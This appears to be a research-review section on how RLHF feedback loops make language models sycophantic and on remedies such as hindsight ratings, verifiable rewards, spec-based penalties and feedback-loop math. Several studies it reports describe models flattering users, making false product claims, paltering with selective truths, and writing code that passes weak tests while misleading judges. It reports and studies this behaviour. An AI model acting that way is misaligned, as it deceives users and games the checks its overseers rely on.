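Ratings may differ not only between people but also when the same person judges a response again a day or a month later. An immediate rating tends to depend on qualities that are easy to notice, such as fluency, confidence or kindness. Later, the person may have thought the response over, seen how the advice turned out, or come to want something else.

Developers could collect ratings after reflection by giving raters more time, showing them arguments against a response before they choose, or asking them again once the consequences are known. They could also try to establish what a person would endorse on reflection, even if that person rarely chooses it in the moment.

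More time and better arguments help a rater only with what can be worked out by reasoning. A rater may catch a faulty step in a calculation this way, but a shopper can't reason out whether a television has the features a chatbot claimed. The shopper can report that if asked again after the purchase. Nobody can directly observe what a person would endorse on reflection, so developers have to infer it from signs such as regret.

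Asking raters again after the consequences are known is also the closest equivalent to the cost of choice in animals, but raters have to notice the harm. If someone loses a friendship by following flattering advice, the loss affects their rating only if they trace it to the advice.

### Simulated consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) that immediate ratings reward a model for raising users' expectations, whether or not those expectations come true. They simulated consequences because waiting for real ones is slow, and some are too harmful to test on people.

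Their chatbots advised customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each scenario had three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot had the full list, while the customer had to ask about the features. The customer had one essential requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television.

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters simulated the customers. It talked to two chatbots, decided what to buy and chose which service it preferred. With immediate feedback, it gave this preference without any further information. With "partial hindsight", it was first told whether the chosen product met the requirement. Each task had 10,000 such comparisons for training.

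The researchers also scored the actual benefit to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, for a maximum of 1.

In the shopping task, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot trained on immediate feedback reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average benefit was −0.71. At least 71 percent of its customers must therefore have bought an unsuitable product. Hindsight training lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised the benefit to 0.18. A training method without a separate reward model gave similar results.

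Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a newer chatbot on 100 people each. Participants shopped for a product that had to meet an assigned requirement and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and could keep or return it. Everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
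| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings of the two chatbots are nearly equal, with the worse one rated slightly higher. An A/B test that used only these ratings would have missed a large difference in benefit.

The study covered only ten scenarios, and the purchases were imaginary. Participants received a fixed payment of $1.10, so they learned the consequences of a bad choice without bearing them. The researchers also told them what to want, so their tastes had no chance to change.

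Hindsight about one choice can also fail to reveal a better one. In one case, a hindsight-trained chatbot told a customer that only a $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks, although a $770 one had them too. The customer bought the $950 model and it met the requirement, so partial hindsight, which covers only the chosen product, didn't expose the false claim. Liang and colleagues also tested hindsight with full information about every option, but real customers seldom learn much about the products they didn't buy.

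The benefits carried over unevenly to other tasks. After hindsight training on shopping alone, average accuracy on tests of false or invented information rose from 44 to 50 percent. The training had little effect on one form of sycophancy, as a measure of how far answers shifted with the user's stated preferences fell only from 68.5 to 66.7 percent.

### Whether a model can distort the simulation

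An immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, and a chatbot's words can change that expectation. In RLHS, a simulator, rather than the user, predicts the outcome, and developers can keep the conversation out of its input. If a chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the user may still buy it, but the claim doesn't change the simulated television's resolution. Liang and colleagues conclude that a model has no incentive to distort the simulation. They say this holds even when the model acts as its own simulator and makes errors, because those errors don't depend on what it told the user.

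They tested this by using the 7-billion-parameter chatbot's own model as the simulator. The average benefit was 0.12, a little below the 0.18 with the larger simulator but far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. However, the outcome in these tasks depended only on listed features and prices, which made it much easier to predict than how a friend will react to an apology.

A model can also exploit a simulator's errors without changing them. Suppose one piece of advice is worth 0.5 and another 0.2, but the simulator scores the second 0.8. If a chatbot initially gives each equally often, training at β = 10 makes it give the worse advice 95 percent of the time. This is ordinary overoptimization of a fixed proxy. If the chatbot and the simulator share the error, the chatbot may favor the worse advice even before training.

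This independence is easy to lose. The simulator has to read the apology the chatbot wrote to predict how the friend will react, so the chatbot's text can influence the prediction again. And if developers build each round's simulator from the latest chatbot, training the chatbot to recommend something may also make the next simulator more optimistic about it. Keeping one simulator fixed would prevent this second problem, but the chatbot could still learn to exploit that simulator's errors.

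A more basic limit of the argument, when applied to runaway escalation, is its assumption that users' preferences are fixed and only their beliefs can be influenced. A user who has grown fond of flattery may learn exactly how the advice turned out and still prefer the flattering response.

### Wanting more than one would choose on reflection

Hindsight corrects mistaken predictions, but people also make choices they would reject on reflection even when they know what will happen. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this behavior in people browsing an online platform. In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a forward-looking side, and what the user really wants is defined as what the forward-looking side prefers.

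After each item, the impulsive side continues with probability p. If it doesn't, the forward-looking side decides whether to stay. That side remains interested after each item with probability q. While it is interested, an item is worth v on average, compared with W for spending the time elsewhere. If the user visits at all, the expected results are

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p)

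For example, let W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.5. Without impulsive browsing, the user views 2 items and gains 4. At p = 0.75, the user views 5 items and gains only 1. Above p = 0.8, the net gain would be negative, so the user stops visiting. A session of 5 items could also come from p = 0 and q = 0.8, with a gain of 10, so session length alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that produces the longest sessions is worse for users than the best available content, it must either have a higher p or hold the forward-looking side's interest longer while offering less value per item. They suggest using surveys to tell which kind a platform has. If users say they wanted to view 2 items but viewed 5, the 3 unwanted items imply p = 0.75. Platforms get far fewer survey answers than clicks, but a few may be enough to show how far to trust the clicks.

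In this model the forward-looking side decides whether to visit, so frequent visits are better evidence of benefit than long sessions, provided users correctly predict their own benefit. Under that assumption, the higher return rates in OpenAI's April A/B tests would have been reassuring. But Kirk and colleagues found no detectable improvement in psychosocial health after four weeks of talking to an AI, even though warm versions increased users' wish for future companionship. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat users as static and leave habit formation to future work.

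### Later judgments of real assistants

In the two-week field study *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate their own AI conversations twice. A browser extension prompted them for the first rating when they asked ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about a topic such as travel, shopping or homework. It prompted them for the second when a related email suggested that they might have acted on the answer.

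The study collected 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Participants changed their trust rating in 40 cases and lowered it in 32 of them. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed.

Trust was the only one of five measures to change statistically significantly (p = 0.045), and with only eight participants, this is weak evidence. The study also had no group that re-rated the conversations without a reminder or related event. Some of the decline in trust could therefore come from the repeated questions, which made one participant more alert to the chatbot's habit of agreeing.

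In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a similar tension on a much larger scale. They analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for those that could distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

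Some users regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers could see only single conversations, so they would have missed any regret users did not express in the same chat. They also note that the high ratings could reflect a real wish to defer to the AI.

Later measurements sometimes confirm an early benefit. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot designed to change how people thought about a breakup. After a month, distress had fallen by 9.8 points in the chatbot group and 7.3 in the control group. The advantage was smaller than after a week but still detectable. A developer who discounted every early sign of benefit would have undervalued this chatbot.

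How long to wait depends on how slowly the consequences appear. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, Liang and colleagues show that stopping after N steps changes the measured difference between two models by at most

γ^(N+1)·R / (1 − γ)

where R is the range of possible rewards per step. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. Harm that builds up over months, such as dependence on a companion, therefore requires a long follow-up.

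Many people drop out of long follow-ups. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, and only 439 answered again about a year later. The researchers adjusted for this statistically. Ratings used for training would need a similar correction, or the next model would learn mainly from the people most willing to reply.

### The effect on the loop

None of these studies of real assistants used the later judgments to train a model. The two-line model can show what would happen if developers did. Let h be the share of ratings that people give after reflection, and suppose that their reflective taste is v0 + d·m. Here v0 is how strongly people would reward the trait on reflection without exposure, and d is the effect of exposure on that judgment. The loop gain becomes

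g·((1 − h)·c + h·d) / k

The table uses k = 0.2, g = 0.1 and c = 3, so the loop runs away when all ratings are immediate. The last column also uses v0 = 1.

| Effect of exposure on reflective taste, d | Loop gain if half the ratings are reflective | Reflective share needed for stability | Final level of the trait if all ratings are reflective |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | more than 1/4 | 0.33 |
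| 0 | 0.75 | more than 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | more than 1/2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.13 | more than 2/3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.25 | no share is enough | none |
| 3 | 1.5 | no share is enough | none |

Reflective ratings reduce the loop gain only if exposure shapes them less than it shapes immediate ratings. They have no effect on the gain at d = 3. They lower it at d = 2, but the trait keeps increasing even if developers use only reflective ratings.

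People may also simply like flattery less on reflection, which means a lower v0. That displaces the equilibrium without restoring one.

Ratings given after reflection can become a restoring force if the harm users notice grows with the trait. If more flattery causes more damage and users notice, their ratings fall as flattery increases, which makes d negative. Harm that stays the same at every level of flattery only lowers v0.

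Delay alone slows the loop but does not change the threshold for runaway. With a = 0.5 and only immediate ratings, using ratings four rounds older would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 rounds to about 18.

The studies of hindsight and delayed ratings mostly show that v0 is lower than w0 and provide little evidence about d. An experiment that measured c by comparing users of a flattering model with users of a neutral one could also measure d if both groups rated the same advice again after learning how it turned out.

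Kirk and colleagues found that participants rated warm versions of the model more engaging but no more helpful, and the helpfulness result did not detectably change over 20 sessions. This suggests that judgments of usefulness can stay stable under repeated exposure, but participants gave them right after each conversation, so they are only partial evidence about ratings given after reflection. Exposure also reduced the appeal of warmth in that study, which would dampen escalation in a model trained on engagement ratings. Training on helpfulness ratings instead would remove some of that damping, but it would also remove nearly all of the reward for warmth, leaving little to drive escalation.

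### When reflection itself drifts

The main objection to reflective ratings is that d may not be small. People who have had an agreeable assistant for years may come to think that good advice should be agreeable, and apply that standard however long they reflect. They may also have fewer bad outcomes to learn from. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery made people less willing to repair a relationship, and someone who never apologizes doesn't find out whether an apology would have worked.

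People may also reflect with the model's help. Sharma and colleagues describe users who let the AI decide whether a partner was abusive, or told the AI that it knew better than they did. If such users ask the same AI whether its earlier advice was good, their second judgment may be no more independent than the first. Even the follow-up prompts of Gebreegziabher and colleagues included a language model's summary of the participant's browsing.

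Suppose that d is 0 for people who reflect unaided and 3 for those who consult the current model. With the numbers above, a loop that uses only reflective ratings is stable if fewer than two-thirds of raters consult the model. If developers make half the ratings immediate ones, the limit falls to one-third.

Standards can also change without being corrupted. A person might learn from an assistant to handle arguments more calmly, and be glad of it. Sharma and colleagues count a conversation as harmful only if it leaves people with false beliefs, value judgments that are not their own, or actions that conflict with their values, so deferring to the AI is not harmful in itself. But they also hold that people must discover their own values, which makes this test hard for an outsider to apply, and someone whose values have drifted may sincerely say that nothing is wrong.

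Developers could instead ask people what they want from an assistant before they start using it, and later have them judge its advice against that record. This would keep d near zero, but it would ignore anything people had learned since. Another option is to have people reflect with a friend, a professional or a different company's model. The other model may be a poor check because different companies' models tend to have similar values, and the friend may use the same assistant.

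## Checks against ground truth

For some tasks, such as arithmetic problems, developers can base the reward on fixed facts instead of ratings from people, whose standards can drift even when they reflect. A program compares the model's answer with the known one, tests its code, or checks each step of a proof. The response usually earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and some developers add a stage of it after preference training.

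Users' preferences don't affect a verifiable reward. If years of flattery lead people to want agreement even when they get a sum wrong, the correct answer still earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. In the two-line model, a verifiable reward works like the outside signal in the GPT-4o example, which stabilized the loop once that signal made up more than a third of the reward.

This assumes that the trait is the same across all tasks. Suppose half the training prompts are math problems with a factual check, and the other half ask for advice, with users rating the responses. If a model that stops deferring to users in math also stops deferring in advice, the loop gain is 0.75. If it learns the two behaviors separately, the gain for advice is still 1.5, and deference in advice can escalate without limit while the math scores look fine.

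### Traits that accompany correct answers

Rewarding correct answers can also strengthen a trait that the reward does not measure. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) compares this to a breeding experiment begun in 1959, in which a Soviet geneticist selected silver foxes only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears and curled tails.

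To track such changes in language models, they use an equation that George Price introduced in 1970 for traits under natural selection. Let s be a response's score for some trait, and T the model's average score. Let ω be the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

change in T = Cov(ω, s) + average of ω·Δs

where Δs is the change in the score of the same response, and the covariance and the average are taken over the old model's responses. The first part is the selection term, which is positive when training makes responses with more of the trait more probable. The covariance theorem of Shapira and colleagues is this term for the ideal result of preference training. The second part is the transmission term. It is zero if the scoring rule is fixed, because a sycophantic response is equally sycophantic whichever version of the model wrote it.

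For example, suppose half of a model's responses flatter the user and score 1 for flattery, while the rest score 0. A training step raises the share of flattering responses to 60 percent, so ω is 1.2 for those responses and 0.8 for the others, and the selection term is 0.10. But if users have grown used to flattery and now score the same responses 0.9, the transmission term is −0.06, and measured flattery rises by only 0.04. A developer who tracks flattery by asking current users would miss more than half of the increase.

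Soubki and colleagues tested the selection term on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a half-billion-parameter language model. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic, such as (36 + 22) × 6 with four possible answers. Most versions of the training included a hint from the user, such as "My guess is B." The model received a reward of 1 for choosing the correct option and 0 otherwise, regardless of the hint.

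The hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the version, and a control version had no hints. Each version had three runs with different random seeds. Each run had 100 updates, each with 16 new questions and eight responses per question.

The researchers then gave every model the same 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints. They measured how much more often a model chose a wrong option when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested another wrong option. A score of 0 means the hint had no influence, and 1 means the model always copied it.

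| Hints right during training | Reward rate from copying the hint | Reward rate from guessing | Influence of wrong hints after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | none to copy | 25% | near zero |
| 10% | 10% | 25% | near zero |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | near zero |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | follows almost every wrong hint |
| 75% | 75% | 25% | follows almost every wrong hint |
| 90% | 90% | 25% | follows almost every wrong hint |

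When the hints were right half the time, half of the copied answers earned nothing, but the models still learned to copy because copying earned more than guessing. Doing the arithmetic would have earned the full reward in every condition, but copying was probably easier for such a small model to learn.

The threshold follows from the selection term. Suppose a model initially ignores the hints, answers correctly with probability A, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other options. With n options and hints that are right with probability p, the covariance between matching the hint and being correct is

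A·(1 − A)·(n·p − 1) / (n − 1)

The covariance is positive when p is above 1/n, which is 25 percent for four options. For open questions with thousands of possible wrong answers, the threshold is close to zero. Real users are right about many things, so a reward for correct answers would often favor agreeing with them. The effect is weaker in a more capable model. Raising A from 25 to 95 percent makes the covariance about four times smaller, but it stays positive.

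A factual check therefore restrains a trait only when the training data separates that trait from correctness. Developers can do this for arithmetic problems by choosing the hints at random. It is harder with real conversations, because people who sound sure of an answer may have good reason to be.

The experiment used one small model, one-letter answers and artificial hints. It also had no penalty for moving away from a reference model, and such a penalty could have limited the change. But a similar effect appears when models learn from examples instead of rewards. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), a model was trained on conversations in which users gave only correct answers to greatest common divisor problems and the assistant confirmed them. After training, the model confirmed wrong answers too.

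Traits of this kind may stop increasing before training ends. Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model while it learned to solve math word problems. Features initially more active in correct answers generally became stronger, and features more active in wrong answers became weaker. Both groups leveled off after about three to five of the 20 updates, while accuracy continued to improve. The Price equation closely matched these changes, but it can't forecast them because calculating ω requires the updated model.

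Evidence from larger models is less direct. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models. Two of these, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, had a stage of training on verifiable rewards after preference training. The table gives their sycophancy scores, in percent, before and after that stage.

| Behavior tested | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
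|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | 63.8 → 67.9 | 45.1 → 45.7 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinions | 81.8 → 93.5 | 92.0 → 93.5 |
| Flattery in personal advice and similar questions | 87.9 → 86.8 | 73.7 → 74.0 |

Only one of the six scores fell, by about 1 point. The lack of improvement on the first test is surprising because it used math and medical questions. But the study did not compare this stage with the same stage without factual rewards, so it can't show that those rewards caused the increases. The results do suggest that adding a stage of verifiable rewards is not enough to remove sycophancy.

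Yang and colleagues also found that most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. When the models had learned only from example responses, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent as high as after preference training. Sycophancy learned from an older model's example responses could therefore persist even if every later reward were based on facts.

### Checks that cover only part of the truth

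A reward tracks correctness only as well as the test behind it does. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens when judges can't fully check the answers. They gave 35 people three minutes each to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, and 10 students ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, people approved the responses more often, but the responses were barely more likely to be correct.

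People also accepted a larger share of the wrong responses. On the reading task, that share rose from 41 to 65 percent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 percent with another. For programs, it rose from 30 to 48 percent.

The reward for programming was a factual check, but a weak one. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program earned the reward by passing the two easiest. The trained model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs could pass every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded full correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often when it was wrong.

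A later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, cast doubt on the reading experiment. It reports that the code cut the passages so short that about 87 percent of the questions could not be answered, and that the reward model never received the passage. With full passages, a newer language model and a few other changes, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent.

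When the critics cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as it had in the original setup. They reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human study. In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues argued that the missing passage was realistic because people with limited time can't check a long document either.

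The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but it strengthens the case for giving judges the facts. In the rerun, the reward model had been trained on general human preferences rather than an answer key. Training against it still made the model much more accurate once both models had the full passage.

### Misleading people with true statements

Factual checks work best against explicit false claims. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) returned to the shopping task from their work on hindsight and examined what a chatbot with 8 billion parameters told customers. When its information showed that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, the chatbot claimed the product had it in 12 percent of cases before RLHF and 68 percent after. When it had no information about the feature, the rate rose from 21 to 85 percent. Its estimates of what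 was true changed much less than its claims. A program that compared the claims with the product list would catch all of these errors.

But RLHF also led to more paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. One example in the study is a chatbot that praises an investment fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risks, an omission that checking each sentence for accuracy would not catch.

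In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modeled a sycophantic chatbot that can only tell the truth. A user starts undecided about a question such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round, the user expresses one of two opposing views, with a probability equal to their current confidence in it. The chatbot has two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth, and reports whichever one better supports what the user just said. The user then updates their belief by the rules of probability, assuming the chatbot chose between the two pieces of evidence at random.

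An impartial chatbot would report evidence for the false view 40 percent of the time. If the user has just expressed that view, the sycophantic chatbot reports evidence for it whenever at least one of the two pieces supports it, which happens 64 percent of the time. If the user has expressed the true view, it reports evidence for the false one only when both pieces support it, or 16 percent of the time. If q is the user's confidence in the false view, the overall probability of hearing evidence for it is

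0.16 + 0.48·q

This is above one-half when q is above about 71 percent, and the false belief then tends to strengthen itself, even though the chatbot never says anything false. At lower values of q, the user tends to drift back toward the truth. In a conversation of unlimited length, about 15 percent of users would at some point become at least 99 percent sure of the false view, compared with fewer than 1 percent with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that could also invent evidence would mislead about half of users.

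Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of several levels of sycophancy. The truthful chatbot caused more false certainty than an impartial one even when it chose evidence to please the user in only a tenth of its responses. Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic were less vulnerable but not immune. The truthful chatbot misled these users more than the one that invented evidence did, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

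The users in these simulations are idealized, and the feedback loop changes their beliefs within one conversation, not their taste. This loop could still contribute to runaway escalation, because someone who has become certain of a falsehood will probably rate corrections lower.

Some evidence suggests that real people are vulnerable to one-sided arguments. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged AI answers, half of which were wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. When explanations argued only in favor of the answer, a large share of the answers they accepted were wrong. This share was lowest when explanations gave points for and against the answer. Developers could reward models for including the strongest evidence against an answer, but someone would have to decide which omissions matter. That is feasible for a product with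 eight listed features, but much harder for a political question.

### Tone, warmth and advice

There is no answer key for how warm a model should be, and factual tests are a poor substitute. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four chatbot personas, from objective to strongly sycophantic. Personas that changed their factual answers more often under pressure did not necessarily judge users' work more favorably. A model could therefore pass every test of whether it defends correct answers and still overpraise a bad poem.

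A factual check might restrain warmth indirectly. Chandra and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), which found that training models to be warm made them less reliable. If so, a reward for accuracy would work against warmth, at least until the model learned to be both warm and accurate.

Another option is to measure warmth or flattery directly and penalize it. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting λ·s from the reward, where s is the score for an unwanted trait and λ sets the size of the penalty, but they haven't tested this. For a trait that varies on a scale, such as warmth, the penalty only changes w0 to w0 − λ in the two-line model, so it can move an existing equilibrium but can't create one. If the loop gain is above 1 and λ is larger than w0, the model would become colder every round, and users' preference for warmth would decline too.

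Developers can restore an equilibrium with a penalty that grows faster than the trait does. Suppose they subtract ½·e·x² from the reward, where x is how far a response's warmth is from the original model's average. The pull back toward the original then rises from k to k + g·e. With k = 0.2, g = 0.1 and c = 3, the loop is stable when e is above 1. If w0 = 1 and e = 2, the trait settles at 1. Developers would have to choose the target level, since no fact determines it.

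Human behavior could supply a fixed target, which would not move with users' taste. ELEPHANT, the benchmark behind the advice scores from Yang and colleagues, uses GPT-4o to judge whether a response validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the problem. GPT-4o also scores responses written by people, which gives a human baseline. But people who answer strangers online do not necessarily give good advice, and developers would have to keep the judge fixed too. GPT-4o was itself trained on preferences, so replacing it with its successors could bring drifting tastes back into the reward.

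An automated judge is also least reliable where people disagree. When Liang and colleagues asked people to identify paltering, empty rhetoric and similar faults, their agreement was very low, between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge matched the majority 70 to 90 percent of the time, and always did when at least 80 percent of people agreed. Developers can have a model grade responses against written rules, but the rules can't settle every disagreement about how to apply them.

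Some checks need no answer key because they test for consistency. ELEPHANT includes 1,591 pairs of posts about personal conflicts, where the second post retells the first from the other person's point of view. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong is probably siding with whoever is asking. But this test would be easy to game as a training reward, because a model that blamed everyone would get a perfect score. Penalizing the model for blaming both people would also punish some correct answers, since sometimes both are at fault.

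Developers could also try to make a model always behave as it does under a strict check. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) adds a label to each training prompt that describes how strict the evaluator is, then uses a strict label when testing the model. This reduced the rate of false agreement from 48 to 22 percent on average and raised accuracy from 52 to 74 percent. The model learned to respond to the labels in six of the nine training runs but remained sycophantic in the other three. The experiment measured accuracy on questions with correct answers, so it is unclear whether a strict label would also improve a model's advice.

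## Developer specifications that override ratings

A developer can also write down how a model should behave and enforce that standard even when users would rate something else higher. OpenAI has set out such standards in its Model Spec, first published in May 2024, and Anthropic in a constitution for its Claude models. A written rule doesn't change when people's taste does, which makes it a promising source of stability. But its effect on the loop depends on how the developer enforces it and what leads the developer to rewrite it.

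### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) traces how both companies' documents have dealt with sycophancy. In February 2025, OpenAI told its models not to change their stance solely to agree with the user, and to act as a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew about ten weeks later therefore broke a rule the company had already published. *SpecEval* (2025) uses this case to show how far a model can depart from its developer's specification.

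OpenAI has since added to the rule. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the October 2025 version discouraged language that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that white lies go too far when they amount to sycophancy and harm the user's interests. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that the latest revision, of 29 October 2026, reorganized the Spec around five values, including honesty, care and staying faithful to what people intend.

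These rules differ in how easily users can override them. OpenAI (2025) gave every instruction in the Spec one of five levels of authority. The rule about isolation and reliance is a "root" rule, which nobody can override in conversation. At the lowest level, even an implied wish can override a "guideline", so a user who asks for a realistic pirate also gets swearing.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes avoiding sycophancy as a default that users can override. Overriding defaults about truthfulness requires an explicit instruction, because OpenAI does not want these defaults to "quietly drift based on vibes". The company also commits to optimizing responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on its products that doesn't benefit users.

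In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to foster "excessive engagement", and describes flattery, manipulation and enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive. Ye and colleagues conclude that OpenAI treats sycophancy mainly as a failure to provide accurate information, and Anthropic as a failure of character in a trusted adviser. The contrast is less sharp than they suggest, since OpenAI's line about praise also concerns how the model treats the person.

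### From text to training

Developers can apply such a document by having a model judge responses against it. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares two responses according to a written principle, and its choices replace human ones. One principle in the 2023 constitution favored the response "least intended to build a relationship with the user". If the judge's standard stays fixed, these comparisons reduce the share of the reward that depends on users' taste, which lowers the loop gain.

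Developers can also train a model on the specification's text, or on examples written to fit it. In deliberative alignment, OpenAI teaches a model the rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI considers this helpful but incomplete, because a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and behave differently in new situations. In the two-line model, training this way once lowers the trait but leaves the loop gain unchanged. Repeating it every round with the same target adds to k, the pull back toward the original model.

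A release test instead sets a ceiling on a trait. Suppose k = 0.2, g = 0.1, c = 3 and w0 = 1, so the loop would run away without a test, and the developer blocks any model whose trait exceeds 2. Users of a model at the ceiling eventually reward the trait seven times as strongly as they would without exposure, and the next candidate's trait reaches 2.3. The developer blocks that candidate, so users' taste stops shifting, but every new candidate will fail until the developer changes the training. A test can cap only the traits it measures, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025.

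OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and leaves the training recipe out of it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the reward depends on its rules, though they can see how well models comply. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, using the Spec, the conversation and a short rubric. A median score of 6 or 7 counted as compliance.

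GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. Some of this improvement comes from testing older models against rules OpenAI wrote after it had trained them. The test has fewer than three prompts per clause, all of them simple everyday requests, so it gives little information about any single behavior such as sycophancy, which OpenAI evaluates separately.

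### Constant and growing penalties

A rule can also enter the reward as a penalty. Suppose the developer subtracts a constant λ for every unit of the trait. The first line of the two-line model becomes

m(next) = (1 − k)·m + g·(w − λ)

Taste still settles at w0 + c·m, so the equilibrium is

m* = g·(w0 − λ) / (k − g·c)

As with a constant penalty on warmth, the loop is stable only when g·c is below k. If c = 3 and λ is half of w0, the trait is half as large in every round as it would be without the penalty. But it still doubles about every 11 rounds, so the penalty only delays the escalation by about 11 rounds.

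Now suppose the developer measures the trait's average level in the latest model and sets the penalty per unit to s·m. Then

m(next) = (1 − k − g·s)·m + g·w

m* = g·w0 / (k + g·s − g·c)

and the loop is stable when g·c is below k + g·s. This has the same effect on stability as a penalty on the square of each response's warmth, but the developer only has to adjust one weight between rounds. The table uses k = 0.2, g = 0.1 and w0 = 1.

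| Effect of exposure, c | Equilibrium without a penalty | Constant penalty, λ = 0.5 | Growing penalty, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1.9 | 10 | 5 | 0.48 |
| 3 | none | none | 1.0 |
| 5 | none | none | none |

Dividing the stability condition by g gives c < s + k/g. Training harder shrinks k/g, the protection the reference model provides, but does not shrink s. But s has an upper limit, because a very large penalty makes each round overshoot. At c = 3 and a = 0.5, the trait swings ever more widely between too much and too little once s passes 17.

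Many written rules are pass-or-fail, so their penalty has a different shape. Suppose warmth is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and an original average of 0, and every response with warmth above 2 loses one point. By the covariance theorem, the push against warmth under weak training is 0.05β when the model's average is 0 and 0.40β when the average reaches the limit. It is only 0.004β when the average is 3 units past the limit, because nearly every response fails and a slightly less warm one would usually fail too. Users' taste for warmth, w, produces an opposite push of β·w, so this penalty can offset a taste of at most 0.4.

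A pass-or-fail rule works best before the trait passes the limit. Guo and Wolfe's scoring is pass-or-fail, since a 5 counts the same as a 1, but they present it as an evaluation, not a training reward.

### A penalty that cancels the reward for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty that depends on the ratings. They require that training not make a model agree with users' false beliefs more often than it did before. Many policies meet this requirement, so they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. They aim to remove the increase in sycophancy while keeping as much as possible of what else the model learned from ratings.

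They prove that exactly one such policy exists for each prompt. Developers can obtain it by subtracting λ* from the reward of every response that agrees with the false belief, where

λ* = max(0, (1/β)·log(M1/M0))

M1 is the average of exp(β·r) over the starting model's agreeing responses, and M0 is the same average over its corrections.

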